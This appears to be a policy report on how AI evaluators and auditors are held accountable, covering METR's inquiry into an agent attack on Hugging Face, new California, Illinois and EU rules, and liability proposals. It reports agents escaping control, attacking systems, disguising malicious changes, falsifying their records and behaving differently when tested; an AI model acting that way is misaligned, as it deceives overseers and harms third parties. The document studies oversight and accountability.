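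METR charged no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) highlighted this as a problem for the independence of such inquiries. METR could probably have paid the sum itself, since it was about 0.6 per cent of what METR had just raised. It depended on OpenAI much more for access than for money, because it could not have bought the transcripts or permission to process 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute, ten times its initial limit.

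The investigators' use of the credits is more troubling, because they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The model wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have been too harsh. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. They could not have covered the material in six days without AI help, though a model from another developer might at least have had different biases.

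OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, which it limited to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The investigators kept the right to say whether important material was missing, and they stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they had marked it. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. In a footnote, they acknowledged, more frankly than most certifiers do, that they had worried their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Future access is part of *B* in the earlier inequality, where *B* is the certifier's gain from a favourable finding.

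Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, disagreed about the inquiry's value. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the investigators but argued that no other industry would call the result independent. They wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

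The critics are right about the terms, but the inquiry told the public more than OpenAI's own account did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's report contained almost none of the models' actual reasoning. METR's report quoted it at length. The outsiders' assessment also helped OpenAI, whose *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that it informed the company's own analysis.

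### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing earlier signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

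These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta argues OpenAI is a public nuisance, which in law means a danger to the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. As evidence of its good faith, it cited the technical and independent reports published since the attack, which include work by outside investigators.

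The complaint names two OpenAI entities but no evaluator. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets the state add people or companies later. There seems to be no well-known case of anyone suing or penalising an AI evaluator over its findings, though a dispute under a confidential contract might never become public. This case gives little reason to sue one, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, mostly with a model not meant for release, and OpenAI needed no outside approval for it. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release and that testing them just before deployment is not enough.

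Evaluators' files could still matter in the case. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, over three times as many as their public report. Bonta complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If a court ordered the private report's release, developers might become warier of letting evaluators write such reports.

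### Why a wrong verdict is hard to prove

Someone who blames an evaluator for a disaster has to show that it misjudged the model that did the harm, as that model was configured at the time. This can be hard, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR published its evaluation of the model on 26 June 2026, and about two weeks later copies of it were helping to attack Hugging Face. But those copies ran without the filters that block hacking requests in the public product, because OpenAI had switched them off. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, although they were not allowed to investigate this. The attack is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the released product, and would be weak evidence against anyone who had approved it.

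A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic searched 414 transcripts of the final Claude Opus 4 in simulated situations and found five in which the model seemed to remark that the situation was not real. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did so 18 times in the same simulations. Anthropic did not yet have the data to say whether the models behaved differently when they made such remarks.

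In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they thought they were talking to, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. After an accident, an evaluator could truthfully say that the model had behaved well in every test, and it might be impossible to tell whether the evaluator had been careless or the model had behaved better because it was being tested.

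People also disagree about what would count as too dangerous. As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections it calls ASL-3, but said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. An evaluator who had judged the model to be above or below that threshold could hardly be proved wrong, since the developer that set the threshold did not know whether the model had crossed it.

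The worst harms are also rare, and tests are poor at ruling out rare events. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about three times in 10,000. For a model used a million times a day, that rate would allow up to about 300 failures daily.

A disaster doesn't settle whether the evaluator was careful, either. Suppose 80 per cent of evaluators are careful and the rest careless, and that disaster follows 1 per cent of approvals by careful evaluators and 3 per cent of approvals by careless ones. If a disaster happens, there is still a 57 per cent chance that the evaluator was careful. If nothing happens, the chance barely rises above 80 per cent. A court would learn more from the evaluator's test logs and internal messages than from the disaster.

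### Compared with older certifiers

METR's funding arrangement is better than that of the auditors, rating agencies and notified bodies whose clients pay them. Its donors play a role somewhat like the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial. But that trial also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, whereas AI developers still choose which evaluators to admit.

AI evaluators get much less access than their counterparts in medicine or accounting, where companies must open their data or their books to get an approval they need. An AI developer can usually release a model without approval. More documents alone would not solve this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The Hugging Face investigators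 did speak in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside developers, with about the same access as the company's risk staff. The evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove proprietary or sensitive material but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo warned that evaluators who worked alongside the staff would come to see them almost as friends, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Their concern is reasonable, since the advisers studied by Moore and colleagues strongly favoured their clients. But outsiders who visit for two days see little, so closer contact may be worth some loss of independence if others check the evaluators' work.

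AI evaluators have no equivalent of the detailed rulebook that auditors follow. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's past incidents, whether its internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. These proposals could in time become a professional standard. METR describes its evaluations partly as a way to "pilot third-party evaluator arrangements".

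Evaluators also get less feedback from failures than certifiers in older industries. Aviation has compulsory crash investigations and drug companies must report serious side effects, but AI developers disclose many incidents voluntarily. METR has documented dozens of incidents and wants developers to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

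An AI agent can leave a nearly complete record of what it did and how it reasoned, which crash investigators never have for a pilot. But an agent can falsify this record, as some of the agents in July had begun to do, and the record is useful only to people the developer allows to read it.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and investigated an attack involving the same model in July and August. It therefore faced the conflict that David Graham saw at the FDA, between approving a product and judging it later. None of the investigation's seven questions was about whether the June evaluation should have given any warning.

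## What the law now asks of AI evaluators

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names no evaluator, and the laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 would not have changed that. They set out who may audit AI developers, how independent those auditors must be and what they must write down, but they give an injured person no new right to sue an auditor. The European Union's AI Act doesn't create one either. Most of the audits test whether a company followed certain rules or whether its internal controls work, so an auditor could do one well without forming an opinion on whether the model is safe.

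| Rules | Who must follow them | From | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI controls that state law requires | January 2029 | A state agency, which can strike the auditor off its register |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want to be IVOs | Criteria due by January 2028 | The same agency, which can end the designation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers, which must hire an auditor | January 2028 for audits | The attorney general, who can sue the developer |
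| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of the systems, and notified bodies | December 2027 for most systems | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The European Commission |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | September 2026 | Nobody |

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

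This definition probably leaves out much of what frontier evaluators do. An earlier California law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 lets developers design their own ways of managing risk, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. An audit of whether a developer follows its framework would probably be a covered audit, but a test of whether a model can write malware probably wouldn't, so METR and Apollo might not need to register for most of their present work.

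Auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Audits must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Since no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, this duty may require little of auditors at first.

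The rules on independence are more definite:

- An auditor may not take on a client if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, including any system or control that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way.
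- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The second rule addresses the conflict of interest at Andersen. It could also apply to an evaluator that builds a developer's safety tests and later audits them. The third would cover the federal inspector who negotiated for a job with an oil company while inspecting its platforms. But it stops applying when the audit ends, so an auditor could accept a job with the client the next day. Earlier drafts would have made auditors wait 12 months. That waiting period resembled the narrow kind of ban that Kempf, who studied analysts at Moody's, thought would do the least damage.

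At the end of an audit, the auditor gives the client a report with the results, supporting evidence and suggested remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. It then signs and dates a statement that it conducted the audit as the law requires. The statement does not certify that the AI is safe.

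The disclosure of limitations could still help in court. If the law had covered the audit in the earlier example, with its forty hacking tests, the evaluator would have had good reason to mention the attack it cut short, and its silence would be easier to criticise. The law also makes auditors keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so the log should still exist when someone sues.

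Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Those standards are much more developed than anything in AI evaluation, but accountants wrote them without frontier models in mind.

Enforcement relies on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fines and does not provide for routine inspections like those the PCAOB carries out on accountants, although the agency can add regulations. A client has little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient. The auditor's employees are the most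 likely to know about it, and the law forbids auditors to stop them from reporting a suspected breach or punish them for doing so.

AB 1405 does not mention private lawsuits, so an injured person would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and could cite a breach of the rules as evidence of carelessness. A claim under section 552 of the *Restatement*, based on a public duty to supply information, would be hard to make because the auditor has to give its report only to the client.

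### California's verification organisations

On the same day, the governor signed SB 813, which covers auditors that want the state to designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The scheme is voluntary, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* points out. No developer has to hire an IVO, and evaluators can keep working without the designation.

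According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. Applicants will have to describe their staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't stop companies from rehiring lenient certifiers, which is the more common problem in the economic models.

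The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. When writing them, it must consider departures from appropriate standards, serious misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

A false approval is not on that list, though the first draft would have let the state revoke an IVO's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. That would have held IVOs accountable for outcomes, whereas the final law mostly judges them by how they work. An IVO could still lose its designation over an approval bad enough to cast doubt on its competence.

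Once a year, each IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. It doesn't have to report how many systems it assessed or how its past verdicts turned out, so legislators will learn little from these reports about whether an IVO tends to be right.

### How approval would have counted in court

SB 813 originally went further. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the draft of 26 March 2025, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these bodies. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant who proved the system was certified would defeat the claim even if they had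 been careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

The defence would have protected the developer of a certified system and also the companies that used it. The committee imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer. The only penalty the draft provided for the certifier was the possible loss of its designation.

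At the committee's hearing that April, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had already agreed to weaken this protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the next version, dated 1 May, which created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. A court would assume this unless the claimant overturned it with admissible evidence. Companies that only used the system would not benefit from the presumption, although the earlier protection had covered them.

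The change was larger than it may sound, because a presumption that can be rebutted with evidence of carelessness probably adds little protection. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to produce that evidence anyway.

Legislators dropped the presumption from the bill when they replaced the attorney general's role with a new state commission, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a later draft in which that commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors to use. On 24 August 2026 legislators removed the commission and both standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those amendments but still thought it premature for one state to create its own system of IVOs.

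The final law has one sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI. It makes an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Judges had taken a similar view of compliance with professional standards in *United States v. Simon*.

Suppose that, in the earlier hospital attack example, a designated body had approved the model and the developer had read the log that recorded the near miss. Under the first draft, the dead patient's family would have lost its case against the developer unless it could prove intentional misconduct. Under the second draft, the log would probably have overturned the presumption, and the case would have continued much as if nobody had certified the model. Under the law as passed, a jury can hear about both the audit and the log and decide how much weight to give each.

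The final wording of SB 813 refers to an audit having been performed, whatever it found, so a critical audit that the developer ignored could help the family. The sentence also applies only to people sued for developing, modifying or using AI. If the family sued the evaluator instead, SB 813 would neither protect the evaluator nor make it liable.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois has gone further by requiring some developers to commission an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in early July 2026. Its audit requirement covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. California and New York have similar laws on frontier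 developers but do not require audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the act. In the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit is a little narrower. It covers the section on safety frameworks, published reports and truthful statements, but not the separate section that gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

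The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous. If it sets them too high and then follows them, an honest auditor will report that it complied. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. That assessment could reveal that the developer doesn't apply its framework in practice, but it is not a test of the model.

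Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether METR's free use of models would count. The auditor must also be competent, with experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because accountants may lack the technical knowledge and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, two powers that researchers took away from factories in the Gujarat trial.

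Auditors will have better access than most evaluators have now. They can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require them to read this material on its premises, without taking notes or keeping copies. PCAOB inspectors judge an audit by its file, and the courts in the PIP case relied heavily on records of what the auditors could have seen. If an auditor has no notes or copies, both it and a claimant may later struggle to show whether it was careful.

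The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

The act penalises only developers, so an auditor who wrongly certifies compliance faces no penalty under it. If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue of $500 million.

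The act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it does not affect existing remedies. Someone injured by a model could still sue the auditor for negligence, and might have a slightly better argument than in California. Because the law requires a public report, the claimant could argue that the auditor had a public duty to supply the information. The auditor would reply that the duty to publish belongs to the developer, and that the audit certified compliance with a framework, not the safety of a model.

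### Europe's two systems

The European Union's AI Act treats high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models very differently. High-risk systems include software for hiring, policing and medical devices. Before selling one, a company must show that it meets the act's requirements, and for most uses the company may do the assessment itself. It needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly in two situations. One is when the system identifies people by their faces or other physical traits and the company has not fully applied official European standards. The other is when the AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body, as many medical devices do.

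These rules are not yet in force for most systems. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the EU deferred the act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess and may not sell them advice. They must also carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless their national government accepts the liability. None of the American laws includes a measure to ensure that a certifier can pay for its mistakes. But the act doesn't set an amount of cover, and TÜV Rheinland's experience suggests that the liability can be large. By Shavell's reasoning, the insurance will also do little to make notified bodies careful unless insurers can recognise careless work and charge more for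 it.

National authorities can suspend a notified body or withdraw its status, and the body can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The act does not give injured people a right to claim damages from the body. They would probably have to rely on national law, as the women with PIP implants did, and French and German courts might disagree again. A revised EU directive on product liability, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software. It lets victims claim from manufacturers and certain other suppliers, but does not include notified bodies among them.

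General-purpose models, which include frontier models, come under a separate part of the act that has no notified bodies or certificates. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce any serious risks they find. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

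Most of the provisions on evaluators hired by developers are in the voluntary code of practice. The act does not require these evaluators to register, buy insurance or answer to a regulator. A firm that certifies a face-recognition system may therefore need liability insurance, while one that checks whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon does not.

### The White House accord and federal testing

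On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page safety accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a separate internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports.

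Judging whether controls work is more demanding than checking whether a company followed its own policy, because the auditor has to look at results. It still doesn't establish that the model is safe, because the model might have a dangerous ability that nobody designed a control for. The board committee resembles an American company's audit committee, except that Mascellino doesn't say that it can choose the outside auditor.

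The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls, or by agreeing to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. Illinois's law may provide a little indirect enforcement, since it will forbid developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claimed to have had an independent assessment could break that rule.

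The federal government also tests some models before release, under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the final order gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in a draft. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Newsday. Participation is formally voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

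The leading AI companies agreed to the detailed framework at the White House in early August, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government's testers must do, or whether they ever approve a model. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

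Secrecy also makes it harder to hold those testers to account in court. An unpublished, voluntary framework probably doesn't create the kind of binding duty that let the family in *Berkovitz* sue, and a victim who couldn't read the framework would have trouble showing that anyone had failed to follow it.

Congress is considering stronger rules. A bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its text, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a developer's safety framework in the same words as the Illinois act. If the bill passed, Illinois could accept the federal audits in place of its own, provided they were at least equivalent.

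The bill would require more of the biggest developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a company with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess it continuously. About five companies would qualify. A verifier that lost its licence could no longer do this work, whereas a Californian evaluator that loses its IVO designation can keep testing models for anyone who will hire it.

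## Proposed duties and liabilities, compared with the evidence

The laws of 2026 give injured people no new right to compensation from evaluators. Reformers disagree about whether that needs fixing and about who should pay for the harm when an approval turns out to be false. Some say evaluators should pay, others say developers, insurers or the state, and a few want evaluators to face less legal risk than they do now. The proposals overlap, so a legislature could combine parts of several.

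### Making evaluators pay

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy (2001) proposed making auditors, investment banks and other gatekeepers pay for their clients' securities fraud even if they had been careful. A gatekeeper would pay part of whatever its client paid in a settlement or judgment. It could limit its share to a fixed percentage, as long as it disclosed the percentage and stayed above a legal minimum.

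After Enron, John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, proposed a rival plan to "convert the gatekeeper into an insurer". It would have capped the gatekeeper's liability at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) compares the two plans. Neither Coffee nor Partnoy thought reputation was a sufficient safeguard. Partnoy argued that a firm's reputation is an asset like any other, so a rational firm will deplete it whenever that is more profitable than protecting it.

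Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, so Coffee's cap would have been about $520 million, or $250 million if only the audit fee counted. Under Partnoy's plan, Andersen's liability would have grown with the damages. Coffee feared that this would bankrupt gatekeepers, since a gatekeeper liable for a tenth of a $50 billion loss would owe $5 billion. Partnoy answered that companies pay out far less than their shareholders lose, and that the average settlement in 2002 was $24.3 million.

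Partnoy also objected that under a revenue cap a gatekeeper owes the same for a small fraud as for an enormous one, so it will take too much care over small dangers and too little over large ones. That is a serious flaw for frontier AI, where the worst harms could be thousands of times the evaluator's fee. The cap is also low. If it is ten times the annual fee, the expected payment exceeds the fee only when the evaluator's chance of having to pay is above 10 per cent. In the earlier example a failure had a 1 per cent chance of coming to light, so the cap would have to be more than 100 times the fee.

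The studies of auditors suggest that liability makes certifiers more cautious. But rating agencies escaped liability after 2010 by refusing consent to be named. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to obtain an evaluation and holding evaluators liable for their reports even if they hadn't agreed to be named. However, the legislature still couldn't force anyone to test the riskiest models.

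Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that strict liability doesn't transfer well from finance. Accountants broadly agree on what "materiality" means, whereas AI researchers still argue about terms such as "fairness". AI evaluators also have to make forecasts, so even careful ones will often be wrong. A supporter of strict liability could reply that this uncertainty is a reason to adopt it. If nobody knows what a careful evaluator would have done, a court will struggle to apply a negligence rule. Partnoy favoured strict liability partly because it avoids costly disputes about inexact standards.

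Compulsory insurance would at least let small evaluators pay damages. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that auditors need insurance designed for their field, because they now rely on general liability cover. But insurance helps victims only if it covers their claims, and the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have insurance without specifying whose claims it must cover. Langenbucher thinks the requirement more likely refers to claims by the manufacturer than by injured people.

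### Licensed verifiers and a safe harbour

The law professor Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, supports a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, opposes the idea but gives a fair account of its rationale. In that account, officials understand AI less well than developers do, and rules they write today will soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep improving their methods.

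Ball would also offer developers a safe harbour from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models* reports that he compares this to telephone fraud, where "the victims have no recourse to sue the phone company". Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during internal work and attacked somebody. The safe harbour would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is weaker when a model gives a criminal expertise they lack, because a telephone only transmits what the caller says.

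Licensing can keep out weak firms, as registration and inspection seem to have done among small American auditors. It could also help clients in AI, who, Brown told Fathom, "can't really tell who's legitimate".

The strongest evidence against regulatory markets comes from New York's emissions tests, where state-licensed garages were more lenient if they had more competitors. The pressure to pass a frontier model would be much greater. A garage that failed a car risked losing only some repair work, but a verifier that failed a model might lose one of its few clients, and the developer would lose its protection from lawsuits.

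Hadfield's supporters reply that the government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil answers that a public body would need expertise to second-guess verifiers, and that private firms were to be used because the government lacks that expertise. Weil's argument goes too far, since checking a sample, as in the Gujarat trial, takes fewer experts than doing all the work. But an overseer would still need its own experts to judge whether the verifiers ran the right tests.

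The safe harbour is harder to defend than the licences. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for a shallow audit. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it, even by following best practice. A developer in that position would probably win a negligence case anyway, so a shield this narrow would mostly save it legal costs and worry.

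Connecticut is trying a compromise. According to Weil, a law it passed in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot scheme. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. California ended up with something similar after legislators removed the stronger protections from early drafts of SB 813.

### A supervised profession

Brundage and colleagues want to turn AI evaluation into an accredited profession. Their contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who would be among those regulated. A nonprofit overseer modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, inspect auditors' work, and fine or disqualify those who broke the rules. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

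Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers could tell how much checking lay behind it.

| Level | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
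| AAL-2 | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; a near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps possible from early 2027 |
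| AAL-4 | Hardware records confirm compliance, even if the company was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year; perhaps possible from late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper two levels assume large investments soon. Readers have repeatedly mistaken other certifiers' narrow findings for broad ones, and the levels address this problem. Brundage and colleagues also want "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Each opinion would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if those conditions changed. A similar rule in aviation would have reopened the safety assessment when Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

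Inspection has done better than any other remedy in the statistical studies, and the Gujarat trial adds evidence for assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but recommend none of these because the evidence is so limited. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle. A $5 million annual audit would cost the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law 1 per cent of its revenue, and bigger companies a much smaller share. Keeping evaluators independent is more difficult. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five frontier developers would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. A common fund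 would solve this problem too, because the evaluator's income would no longer depend on any one developer.

PCAOB inspections improved audits, but many bad ones remained. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) reports that audit regulators around the world found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2017. Coffee doubts that a hospital would be satisfied with errors in 40 per cent of its operations. He argues that auditors compete by cutting costs because managers often want an undemanding audit. He suggests that regulators publish grades for auditors on a fixed curve, so that they can't rate everyone as good, and that holders of a tenth of a company's shares be able to propose a replacement auditor. People harmed by AI have no shares to vote, but an overseer could still publish grades for evaluators.

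A whole profession can also be wrong, as the rating agencies were about house prices. An inspector who checked their files against the accepted method would have found little wrong. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by setting the goals of an audit and letting auditors choose their own tests. That makes a shared error less likely, but, as they acknowledge, it also makes it easier for developers to shop for a friendly auditor.

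The PCAOB's recent history suggests that politicians may weaken an overseer. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint the board, so that no single one could take it over. It is unclear whether the United States would let other countries help choose who inspects the auditors of its most valuable companies. The profession would also start small, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They hope to add academics.

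### Putting insurers in charge of the checking

Weil would leave liability with developers and make them insure against it. The insurer would examine the developer or hire an evaluator to do so, and could demand changes before renewing the policy. Weil's central argument is that "competition yields accuracy only when there is a cost to being wrong". A verifier paid by the developer gains by being lenient, whereas an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the damage.

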